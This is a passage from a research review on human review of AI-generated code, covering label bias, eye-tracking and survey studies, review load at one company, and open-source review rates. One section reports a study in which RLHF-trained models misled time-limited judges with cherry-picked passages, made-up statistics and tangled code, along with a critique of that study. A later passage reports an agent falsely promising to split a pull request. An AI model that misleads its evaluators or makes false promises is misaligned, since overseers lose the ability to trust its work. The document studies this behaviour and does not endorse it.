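Butler and colleagues discuss three earlier studies that did find people judging AI work, or those who used AI, more harshly. Huang and colleagues gave students code patches labeled as human-written or machine-written, and the students rejected those labeled as machine-written more often. Their study predates language models that write code, and the supposed machine author was a fully automatic repair program. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments, on tasks from analytics to creative writing, and found that people place less trust in someone who admits to using AI. Gai and colleagues found that engineers at a large Chinese technology company rated authors who had used AI as 9% less competent.

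At the Chinese company, nearly all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves, and it was close to zero among those who had. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code at least occasionally, so the two results agree. If this explanation is right, the penalty will fade as more reviewers use AI. But other differences between the studies could also explain the results. For example, the Microsoft label described a person who had used a tool and was still responsible for the code, whereas Huang's students believed that a machine had worked alone.

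A reviewer who marks down everything labeled as AI work has raised the bar for accepting it, and will reject good work along with bad. The three penalties therefore don't measure how well reviewers catch errors.

### Reviewers look longer at labeled code

Labeling code as AI-generated does affect where reviewers look. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations while they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Some stretches of code had a header giving the name of a fictional AI tool, a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. People had written all of the code before October 2021, and the researchers had added faults. They rotated the labels so that each stretch was labeled for some participants and not for others.

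Participants spent longer looking at code with the label. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a complicated 25-line passage and about 5 seconds (a third) longer on a six-line one. The difference was negligible for very short or simple code.

The label didn't change how far reviewers' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps are a sign of line-by-line reading and long ones of skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labeled code but didn't read it more thoroughly. Several participants had said in interviews that they did.

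The length of a jump is only a proxy for thoroughness, because people can also be thorough by rereading at the same pace. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so the extra 15 seconds may have helped participants find more faults. We can't tell whether it did, because the researchers didn't score the faults participants found and had told participants in advance that they wouldn't.

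The label was also highlighted on the screen and included a prompt that readers could compare with the code. Of the 32 participants, 14 said they had used the prompt. Some treated it as a specification and went back and forth between it and the code to check whether the AI had followed it. Others read it as documentation. Part of the extra time may have come from this comparison rather than from suspicion, and a notice saying only "AI-generated" might have less effect.

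Comparing the prompt with the code could help, because reviewers often don't know what AI code is meant to do. It could also mislead them. If the prompt asks for too little and the code does only what was asked, the two will match and the reviewer will find nothing wrong.

Twenty participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 changed their criteria according to what they expected AI to get wrong. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect sound logic and untidy code, so they checked style and consistency with the rest of the project, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One developer thought tests usually catch human mistakes, but AI code might pass the tests and "still be logically wrong". Some participants expected such faults where pieces of a program meet rather than inside one piece.

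A label can therefore lead two reviewers to look for different things in the same code, which helps only if their expectations are right. Participants were also less willing to assume that odd-looking code had a purpose when it was labeled as AI-written. A game developer explained that if a person had written something strangely complex, "they went through the effort of writing this", so there was probably a reason. In AI code, the same complexity looked like a mistake. This inference about intent is sensible, and it might help reviewers catch needless code that they would forgive in a colleague's work.

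Two older eye-tracking studies also found that labels change where reviewers look. Khojah and colleagues report that, in a study by Bertram and colleagues, reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written a patch. Tang and colleagues (2024) had 28 students check and repair code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and told only some of them where the code came from. Those who knew searched more and moved their eyes more often between the code and its comments.

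Tang's experiment is the best evidence that knowing the source helps, because the students who knew it also did better on some measures of performance. But there were few students, and they were repairing code, which requires working out what it does. A reviewer can approve a change without doing that. Knowing the source may also have helped more in 2024, when fewer programmers had learned what kinds of mistakes to expect.

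### What reviewers say they do

In surveys, reviewers describe themselves as much more cautious than these experiments suggest. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and those written mostly by AI. 64.9% said they initially trusted the AI ones less, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving them.

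| Share of respondents who ... | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| would block approval if some doubt remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| would pause the review because ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The middle row is encouraging because respondents said that for AI work they relied less on test coverage and more on thinking through what the code would do in important cases. Some said they would rewrite part of the logic themselves as a check. If reviewers actually did this, they should catch more faults of every kind, including some that the tests miss.

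*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), also a survey of 239 practitioners, found that respondents were less willing to accept AI changes that had passed their tests than equivalent human changes, whatever the type of change. The difference was largest for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), where 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's work and 21 were more willing. Refactoring is also where passing tests reveal least about quality, because the goal is better structure and the tests check only behavior. But the questionnaire mentioned low-effort AI contributions and people who submit them and disappear, which may have made respondents more wary.

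A 24-point rise in blocking is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which the label had no detectable effect on decisions. One possible explanation is that people don't know their own habits. In Khojah's study, a test manager said that AI code needed little attention unless there was time to spare, yet spent longer on the labeled segments. Other labels have similar effects. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) gave 37 students patches marked as high or low priority. The students' review times differed with the priority, and they rated the high-priority patches as better, though the researchers had controlled for quality. The students did not report that the priority had influenced them.

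The questions also differ. A survey that asks people about human and AI work side by side invites them to name differences, while each of Singh's developers saw only one label. Rahman's respondents were probably picturing a large pull request, perhaps from a stranger, with nobody clearly responsible for it. The developers in the experiments reviewed a short piece of code they would not have to maintain. The same person might honestly reject the pull request and approve the short piece of code.

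Agarwal and colleagues note that some studies of real projects find lower acceptance rates for AI pull requests than for human ones, while others find higher rates for certain agents. Many of these studies draw on the same dataset. The result depends on which agents and projects the researchers include. Even a clear difference in acceptance rates wouldn't show whether reviewers were catching more faults or rejecting more sound work.

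The survey figures are best read as what reviewers think they should do, though some probably do it when the change is large and they have time. The experiments give no reason to think that an AI label alone makes reviewers do this.

### Can training make errors harder to catch?

Reviewers' hit rates also depend on the errors. A model trained on human ratings could learn to be convincing even when it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people judge a model's work before and after such training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

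In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The researchers knew the correct answers. They hired 35 people with experience in reading and answering questions to judge the reading task, and 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs. The reading judges had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The programming judges had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The judges didn't know which version of the model they were checking, and they earned more for being right.

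The training reward stood in for human approval. For reading, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong work accepted, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
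|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

For programs, the judges' hit rate fell from about 70% to 52%. In the first reading setup, they were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

Approvals of programs rose by 14.3 percentage points after training and mistakes by 14.4, while the share of correct programs barely changed, so practically all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. This means the judges lost sensitivity, in the terms used above, because judges who had simply become more lenient would also have approved more of the correct programs. They tried at least as hard as before, spending slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests.

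The trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent. Before training, an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which the judges noticed. After training, it stuck to one answer and supported it with selected passages or made-up statistics. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges gave up on following the code and relied on running three to five tests, all of which would pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but the judges' own tests found errors only in the untrained model's program.

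This fits Singh's finding that complexity leads reviewers to accept wrong code. It also shows that bad errors can occur in unpolished work. Tidy structure would have helped the judges find the faults in these programs.

Later work has cast doubt on whether ordinary training would produce such a model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that the model had almost no chance to learn to answer correctly. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they could reward only how an argument sounded.

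Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the setup with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. That problem also disappeared when they used the newer model with shortened stories, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. So the original effect was fragile, and the shortened stories weren't its only cause. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answer length, which may have pushed the model toward the dense programs that confused the judges. The researchers didn't retrain that model.

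Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the experiment with human judges, so the numbers in the table still stand as measurements of how often people with limited time accepted certain wrong answers. Their work instead undermines the claim that standard training makes models produce such answers. They do accept that training on people's approval gives models some incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues found that a model rewarded for being correct misled people far less often when it was wrong.

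Both models were small and are now very old. Three minutes is also little time to check an answer about a long story, though it is not unusual for someone glancing through a colleague's AI-written summary. Of the studies here, this reading task comes closest to directly testing whether people catch errors in documents, as opposed to code. The radiologists in the mammography experiment judged suggestions about images, and none of these studies asked anyone to find faults in an AI-written contract, patient record or research paper.

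### When the reviewer is the one who is wrong

As models improve, false rejection becomes a larger part of the problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and graded the final answers automatically against solutions by human experts. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 right. The grading at first counted several of its correct answers as wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

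When an AI answer is marked wrong on a published benchmark, the error may be in the benchmark. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 98 answers that had been marked wrong on expert-written physics questions. It traced 86 to errors in the benchmark, such as a wrong reference answer, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model. Removing the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%. The audit covered only rejected answers, so it couldn't find wrong answers that the grader had accepted, and the true score may be somewhat lower.

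Suppose an AI is wrong on 2% of problems and the reference solutions are wrong on 5%, independently of each other. Then only the AI is wrong on 1.9% of problems, and only the reference is wrong on 4.9%. When the two disagree, the reference is wrong about seven times in ten, so a reviewer who treats every disagreement as an AI error will be mistaken most of the time.

In physics, someone can rework the problem and find out who was right, but false rejections of ordinary work are harder to discover. A false acceptance may be discovered when the program crashes or a customer complains. Rejected work isn't used, so nothing happens to show that the reviewer was wrong. Reviewers therefore get more chances to learn that they were too trusting than too strict.

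Physics problems with a single final answer are a favorable case for AI, and the figures from them don't apply to code review. In METR's study, most false rejections came from the maintainers' own standards, not faulty tests.

### Are AI errors harder to catch than human ones?

None of these experiments, nor any of the eight closely related studies listed in Rahman and colleagues' review of the field, compares how well reviewers detect equally serious errors in AI and human work. The common belief that AI errors are harder to spot may be true, but it rests on practitioners' reports and on arguments about the polish of AI work and the lack of intent behind it.

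The experiments on labels can't test whether AI errors are harder to catch than human ones, because they hold the code constant and change only what reviewers believe about its source. This is the right way to study bias, but it leaves out whatever might make real AI errors different, such as a fault that sits among unusually tidy lines. Wen and colleagues came nearer to a test. They calculated false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the judges faced failures on the same problems. The rate differed by 18 to 24 percentage points between the versions, which shows that one wrong answer can be much harder to spot than another to the same question. But an AI wrote both answers, so the experiment doesn't compare AI errors with human ones.

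A proper comparison would need pairs of submissions for the same task, one by a person and one by an AI, with faults that independent experts consider equally harmful. It would also need sound submissions of both kinds to measure the false-alarm rate. Reviewers would see each submission labelled with its true source, a false source or no source. The researchers could then calculate d' for every combination of author and label, and separate the effect of the errors from the effect of the label. Matching the faults would be the hardest part. If AI makes fewer errors within single lines and more errors in how the parts fit together, as some of Khojah's participants believed, an experiment that matched faults one for one would use a mix that neither kind of author produces.

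The experiments by Khojah, Butler, Singh and Wen give no hit rate or false-alarm rate for whole-level failures, because they tested faults that a careful reader could in principle find in the material on the screen. Khojah and colleagues deliberately removed links to other files, so that each file stood alone. Butler's engineers saw separate snippets, Singh's developers judged a revision to a particular piece of code, and Wen's judges checked one program or one answer at a time. None of the experiments could have included the faulty fix in the mail program, because the fault was in the relation between the change and a product that the participants would never have used. The misses of 30% and more that Wen and colleagues measured came from problems where the judges had everything they needed in front of them.

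A label could still matter more for such faults than it does for small snippets. A reviewer who learns that an agent unfamiliar with the product wrote a change has a specific reason to search for an existing function that does the same job, or to try the feature as a user would. The label would then change where the reviewer looks, which can raise sensitivity, rather than how suspicious the reviewer is. But it would also have to overcome people's tendency to look where they are pointed. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers who started from an AI's review concentrated on the places it mentioned. A header that highlights 25 lines as AI-written could likewise draw attention away from the rest of the program, where the existing function is.

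## What happens to code review when AI multiplies the code submitted?

The reviewers in those experiments had only a few pieces of code to judge, with no others waiting. At work, the longer a reviewer spends on one change, the less time they have for others, and AI has greatly increased the number of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company through such an increase, using records of 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

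### A company that set out to double its output

The company sells customer-support software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set them a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, so He et al. treat their results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

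Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but other things changed at the company too, so the rise alone doesn't show how much AI contributed. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Comparing AI users with everyone else would have been misleading, because early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues.

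Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, a factor of 1.5. Colleagues whose AI use didn't change go from 20 to 24 over the same months, a factor of 1.2. The estimated effect of AI is then 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, or a 25% increase. The researchers did this for all developers at once with a regression:

log(y_it) = α_i + δ_t + β × A_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the number of pull requests that developer i opened in month t, and A_it is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 if not. The term α_i is the developer's usual level, δ_t covers anything that affected everyone that month, such as a holiday or the goal itself, and ε_it is whatever remains. The coefficient β is the effect of AI on a logarithmic scale.

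A version of the estimate that lets the effect grow with use found a 1.46-fold increase in output by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the increase came as the developer used it more. The estimate is causal only if adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues'. Trends before adoption support that assumption, but developers chose when to start. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

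The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers received longer pull requests as well as more of them. This growth suggests that developers did not meet the goal simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in the number of pull requests.

### Where the extra pull requests went

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The table shows how review changed. Its last two columns convert the percentages to counts, based on 100 pull requests in early 2025 and the corresponding 310 or so in April 2026.

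| Pull requests with ... | Share before | Share at the end | Out of 100 before | Out of 310 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% | 39 | 65 |
| only silent approval from people | about 50% | about 50% | 50 | about 150 |
| no human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% | 19 | 260 |

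The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while the median number of approvals without a written comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold, although by then AI reviewed most of the company's pull requests.

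A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to say, or an AI reviewer may already have raised the obvious problems. The records include comments and approvals but not how long reviewers spent reading. Still, if reviewers had examined the additional changes as closely as the earlier ones, we would expect them to have written more comments, unless the changes had become better or AI had caught more of the faults first.

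Some of this was also the company's choice, because late in the period it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The output estimate rests on a comparison between colleagues, but the review figures are simple trends at one company, so they can't separate the effect of higher volume from that of the policy.

Reviewers did not give AI work less attention. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those the company had labeled AI-authored were just as likely as the others to get a human review. After the goal was announced, the AI-labeled pull requests also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision.

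Careful review remained slower than before the surge. Before the surge, nine in ten pull requests with a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's figure for all pull requests recovered because more of them were finished without a written human comment.

### What did not get worse

If weaker review had let many more bad changes through, developers would probably have had to undo or repair more of them. He and his colleagues looked for both.

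Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests at the end of the period than at the start. After adopting AI, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts at the April 2026 level of use, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

To measure repairs, the researchers checked whether the author of a merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository (the project's store of code) within seven days. Authors did so about 5 percentage points more often after an AI-authored change. They may simply have been busier, so the researchers also counted new features, which they expected faulty code to leave unaffected. Those also rose by about 5 points. The estimated difference between the two increases was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, and 0.6 points after 14 days. A true increase in repairs of 2 or 3 points,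 on a base of about 46%, is still possible, but a much larger one is unlikely.

The company tripled its volume and left a third of its pull requests without human review, yet it didn't have to undo a larger share of its work. He and colleagues conclude that this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable, and it also counts against the view that less human review must quickly lead to much more broken software.

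However, neither measure would catch every kind of harm. The researchers had no data on service failures or customer-reported bugs. The repair check covers only fixes by the same author in the same repository within two weeks, so it misses a fault that another team repairs a month later. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall. Without the company's bug tracker, nobody can tell how many fixes repaired old code rather than new AI code. AI tools also write clearer titles, which makes their fixes easier to count.

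Some whole-level failures are more likely than others to show up here. Teams revert mistakes like the faulty mail fix once they notice them. Spatie's two copies of one function would probably never cause a revert, because both worked. An omission could distort the comparison. If an AI leaves out part of a task and the author adds it a week later, the addition may count as a new feature, and a rise in new features makes the rise in bug fixes look harmless.

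Duplication and tangled structure also take time to cause problems. Most of the company's AI-authored code was only months old when the study ended, and the gain in output was much smaller in repositories created before 2022. A study that followed the same code for several years could show whether later changes become slower or riskier.

### A vendor reports more failures

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), based on data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, reports worse results. It says that 31% more pull requests merge without any review, the median review takes about five times as long, and incidents (failures in running software) per pull request have more than tripled. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams and managing the risks the report describes. It says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the findings are specific to organizations that use its platform.

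The incident figure deserves particular caution because it is hard to reconcile with Faros's other numbers. Faros also reports that incidents per month rose by 58%. If incidents rose by 58% and incidents per pull request rose by 243%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet Faros says the rate of merging rose by 16%. Averaging across teams in different ways might explain this, but the headline numbers can't all come from the same totals. The 31% is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 50% to 66%.

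The report doesn't directly contradict He and colleagues, who didn't measure incidents. Both sources found slower review and more unreviewed changes. They differ on what followed, and independent incident data from companies like the one He and colleagues studied would best settle the question.

### How much AI code in open source gets no human review?

Anyone can examine the records of public projects, but they are harder to interpret than they look. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 61% of them and reviews only from AI agents for another 23%. The remaining 16% had some recorded human participation.

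These figures count an approval without comment as no review, because the researchers could not tell whether anyone had looked at the change. By that standard, about half of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company would move from reviewed to unreviewed.

The low rate may also have little to do with AI. In a set of projects where the sample included pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. In the remaining projects, people took part in reviewing only about 10% of the agents' pull requests. Much of the 61% therefore reflects which projects the agents were working in, and many of those projects may review little of anyone's work.

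In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests. Duma and colleagues therefore warn that a comment from a person does not always mean that the person evaluated the code.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) started from the same public dataset but separated pull requests that an agent submitted through its own account from those that a person submitted after working with AI.

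| Merged pull requests | Number | No comment or review from another person |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted by an agent's account | 4,751 | 2% |
| Submitted by a person working with AI | 19,263 | 79% |
| Submitted by a person, no AI identified | 140,042 | 20% |

Much of the gap between 2% and 79% may come from who counts as the author rather than from a difference in oversight. When an agent submits the work, the developer who assigned the task counts as another person, so a single comment from that developer registers as outside attention. If the developer submits the same code personally, any checking they did beforehand isn't counted, because they are the author. Still, the 79% means that a second person rarely commented on the code, which matters if the developer who submitted it didn't understand it.

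The share was highest, at 87%, for people working with AI who had none of their own code in the project when it received its first AI pull request. Newcomers would normally get more scrutiny, and those working without AI did get more comments and reviews than established contributors. Gao and colleagues suspect people use AI for easier tasks. Some of the apparent newcomers may also have been trusted members of the project, because the researchers didn't link accounts belonging to the same person, and they counted anyone who joined after the first AI pull request as having no code there.

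The two studies also differ on human-written pull requests. Gao and colleagues found outside attention for 80% of merged human pull requests, while Duma and colleagues found human participation in only 31% of human ones. They used different samples and probably different definitions of review, so the comparison within each study is more informative than either percentage alone.

Agarwal and colleagues found that, among repositories that had received pull requests from agents, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% by February 2026. Some of the fall may be arithmetic, since a project that receives more pull requests is less likely to leave every one unreviewed. Even so, it runs against the trend at He and colleagues' company, and it suggests that some projects trusted agents at first and later decided to check their work.

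### Why review can be both rarer and longer

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI code than over human code. This does not contradict the finding that most AI pull requests get no human attention, because the two findings measure different things.

Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 projects. For the 11.8% figure, they took the conversations that people had started and counted the comments in each. A pull request that nobody commented on has no conversation, so it can't lower the average.

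AI code can receive less discussion overall even when each conversation about it is longer. Suppose 100 human pull requests and 100 AI ones arrive. People start one conversation each on 80 of the human ones and 21 of the AI ones, in line with the rates that Gao and colleagues found for merged work with and without AI. The conversations about human code average 1.76 comments, as in the study by Zhong and colleagues, for a total of 141. Those about AI code are 11.8% longer, at 1.97 comments, but total only 41, less than a third as many.

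The difference is small, about one extra comment in every five conversations, and the count includes the AI's own replies. AI almost never joined in when people commented on human code, but two-thirds of the conversations they started about an agent's code continued with AI taking part. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent offered to do so, then explained that it couldn't create one. This false promise lengthened the conversation without leading to closer examination of the code.

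People may also choose to comment on the AI changes that look most doubtful, which would make those conversations longer even if AI code were no harder to review on average. The company that He and colleagues studied had a similar pattern. AI-authored pull requests received slightly more human comments than comparable ones, while the share of all pull requests with any human comment fell by almost half.

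### Does review explain why so little of the extra code ships?

If people can't review code as fast as AI writes it, finished software should grow more slowly than code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found such a gap in data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. With all the tools combined, coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases of finished versions rose by 30%.

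The table shows output at each stage as a multiple of what it would have been without AI. Autocomplete, the oldest kind of tool, only suggests code as the developer types. The last column adds agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| Stage | With autocomplete | With all the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.8 |
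| Pull requests opened | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Review can't explain the lost gain in the autocomplete column, because nearly all of it had disappeared by the time developers opened a pull request, before anyone else reviews the code. With all the tools, there is a large drop after that point, from 2.5 to 1.3. Review could account for some of it, but so could testing, fixing problems and deciding what users need. Demirer and colleagues didn't measure review time or separate the effect of review from the others.

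Their economic model treats each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort, which includes review, coordination and design decisions. If output at one stage is multiplied by A and human effort at the next stays the same, output at the next is multiplied by:

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

θ is how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and ρ reflects how easily more output from below can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3. Doubling the output of one stage then raises the next by about 43%, and the stage after that by 25%. Even unlimited output at one stage would raise the next by only 59%, because the human effort would still be missing.

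The model shows how a fixed amount of human work could produce the pattern, but it assumes such a bottleneck at every stage and doesn't identify review as the important one. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of what ships. A project with monthly releases can put twice as many changes in each one without releasing more often.

A shortage of reviewers can reduce the scrutiny each change gets instead of the number of changes merged. Human review fell far behind at the company studied by He and colleagues. The company still merged 85% of its pull requests, down from 91%, because it let more of them through with less human attention. Across GitHub, the number of merged pull requests has also grown faster since early 2025.

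In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Osmani (2026) makes a stronger claim, that review work explains the gap between two figures from GitClear, a company that measures developers' output. Daily AI users produce about four times as much code as non-users, but only about 12% more than they themselves did a year earlier. The first figure compares different people, while the second compares the same people over time, so the gap could arise because productive developers use AI more. A study by He et al. found this kind of difference between early adopters and their colleagues.

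Some of the gap between code and useful software also has causes other than code review. Demirer and colleagues report that new apps on Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the surge to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. These apps had already been released, so a queue of unreviewed code can't have kept people from using them. The apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them.

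## Who bears the extra work of review?

At the company He and colleagues studied, the load per reviewer roughly doubled, but that average doesn't show whose load grew most. Many reviewers report that authors now leave them work that authors used to do themselves. There is much less evidence that this work falls mainly on senior staff, as developers often say, and the most detailed study of that question predates coding agents.

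### How the work moves

An author who uses AI can submit a fix without learning how the surrounding code works. When one reviewer interviewed by Newman and colleagues asked authors why they hadn't done something differently, the answer was "AI just did this and I left it like that."

Someone still has to judge whether the fix suits the product, and not every reviewer can. One interviewee thought subtly wrong changes were a bigger problem when the author didn't know the code well, as with junior engineers or developers from another team. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites research showing that reviewers with more experience of a module are significantly less likely to miss defects in it. A team therefore has good reason to send doubtful changes to the same few experienced reviewers.

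Reviewers used to save effort by trusting colleagues with a good record. One interviewee said that every change now needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code", because a good record is weak evidence about code the colleague may not have read. Reviewers still use such cues, though. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, engineers rated identical code as worse when it was attributed to a junior, and the size of this penalty didn't differ significantly between senior and junior reviewers.

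Authors also have little incentive to do the checking themselves. A respondent quoted in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* objected to AI work that saves the author ten minutes but takes the reviewer an hour. The team loses 50 minutes in that case, but the author still gains ten. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) compares reviewers' time to a shared pasture, where each herder gains by adding a cow but all of them share the harm from overgrazing. Companies add to the problem when they reward people for the number of pull requests they submit but give no credit for reviewing.

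### What reviewers at one company report

Newman and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on what reviewers experience. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code there. The survey, run in July and August 2026, drew 2,590 usable responses.

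Only people who had reviewed code professionally before AI-assisted authoring answered the questions about what had changed, and each was asked only some of them. The percentages below therefore come from 242 to 322 people per question, far fewer than 2,590. People who answered a question but are not counted in its percentages saw no change or were neutral.

| Since AI-assisted authoring ... | More often, or agree | Less often, or disagree | Statistically significant at the 5% level? |
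|---|---|---|---|
| Changes are too large | 60% | 13% | Yes, worse |
| The author can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% | Yes, worse |
| Reviews are less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% | Yes, worse |
| Code is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% | Yes, worse |
| Review is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% | Yes, worse |
| Review feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% | Yes, worse |
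| The author should have caught the problems | 35% | 28% | No |
| Code ignores the project's conventions | 33% | 34% | No |
| There is too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% | No |
| The description lacks needed context | 20% | 47% | Yes, better |

These answers show the direction of change but not its size. When asked how often they currently had each problem, 47% of respondents said changes were too large at least half the time, but only 24% said authors couldn't explain a change that often. Most reviewers at this company still usually get an explanation when they ask.

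In the lower rows of the table, the survey shows no clear increase in reviewers finding problems that authors should have caught, which suggests that authors haven't simply stopped checking their work. Descriptions have improved, even though more reviewers say that authors can't explain their changes. Both could happen if AI writes the description as well as the code. A reviewer would then have a fuller description, but the author couldn't answer questions about what it leaves out.

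Reviewers were also more likely to say that pressure to review quickly had increased (42%) than decreased (13%). Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. The evidence that review increasingly interferes with reviewers' other work was weaker. Although 32% said this happened more often and 21% less often, the difference wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

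The survey's response rate was 9%. Reviewers who were annoyed by AI code may have been more likely to answer, while the most overloaded may have had no time to, so the bias could go either way. Respondents also had to remember what review was like before AI. The survey is good evidence that many reviewers at one company feel worse off in specific ways, but it doesn't measure how many hours of work moved from authors to reviewers.

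### What authors leave undone

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) asked about this transfer more directly. Of its 239 respondents, 78% said they had to review more pull requests after AI-authored ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant.

The researchers also asked how it felt to review code that someone had worked hard on, compared with code produced by a prompt. Of the 128 people who gave answers detailed enough to classify, 55 described low-effort AI submissions that left them to debug, validate or think about unusual cases. One complained of authors "treating the reviewer as a human debugger". Twenty-two people, some of whom may also be among the 55, said reviewers should judge the code and the author's responsibility for it, however the author produced it.

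The paper calls the leftover work "reviewability debt". A pull request has it when it looks complete but nobody has settled what the change is for, how much it should cover, whether it works or who will maintain it. Even a correct change can have this debt. If an AI reorganizes a payment module and all the tests pass, the reviewer may still have to find out whether other teams rely on the old structure, because the author never asked.

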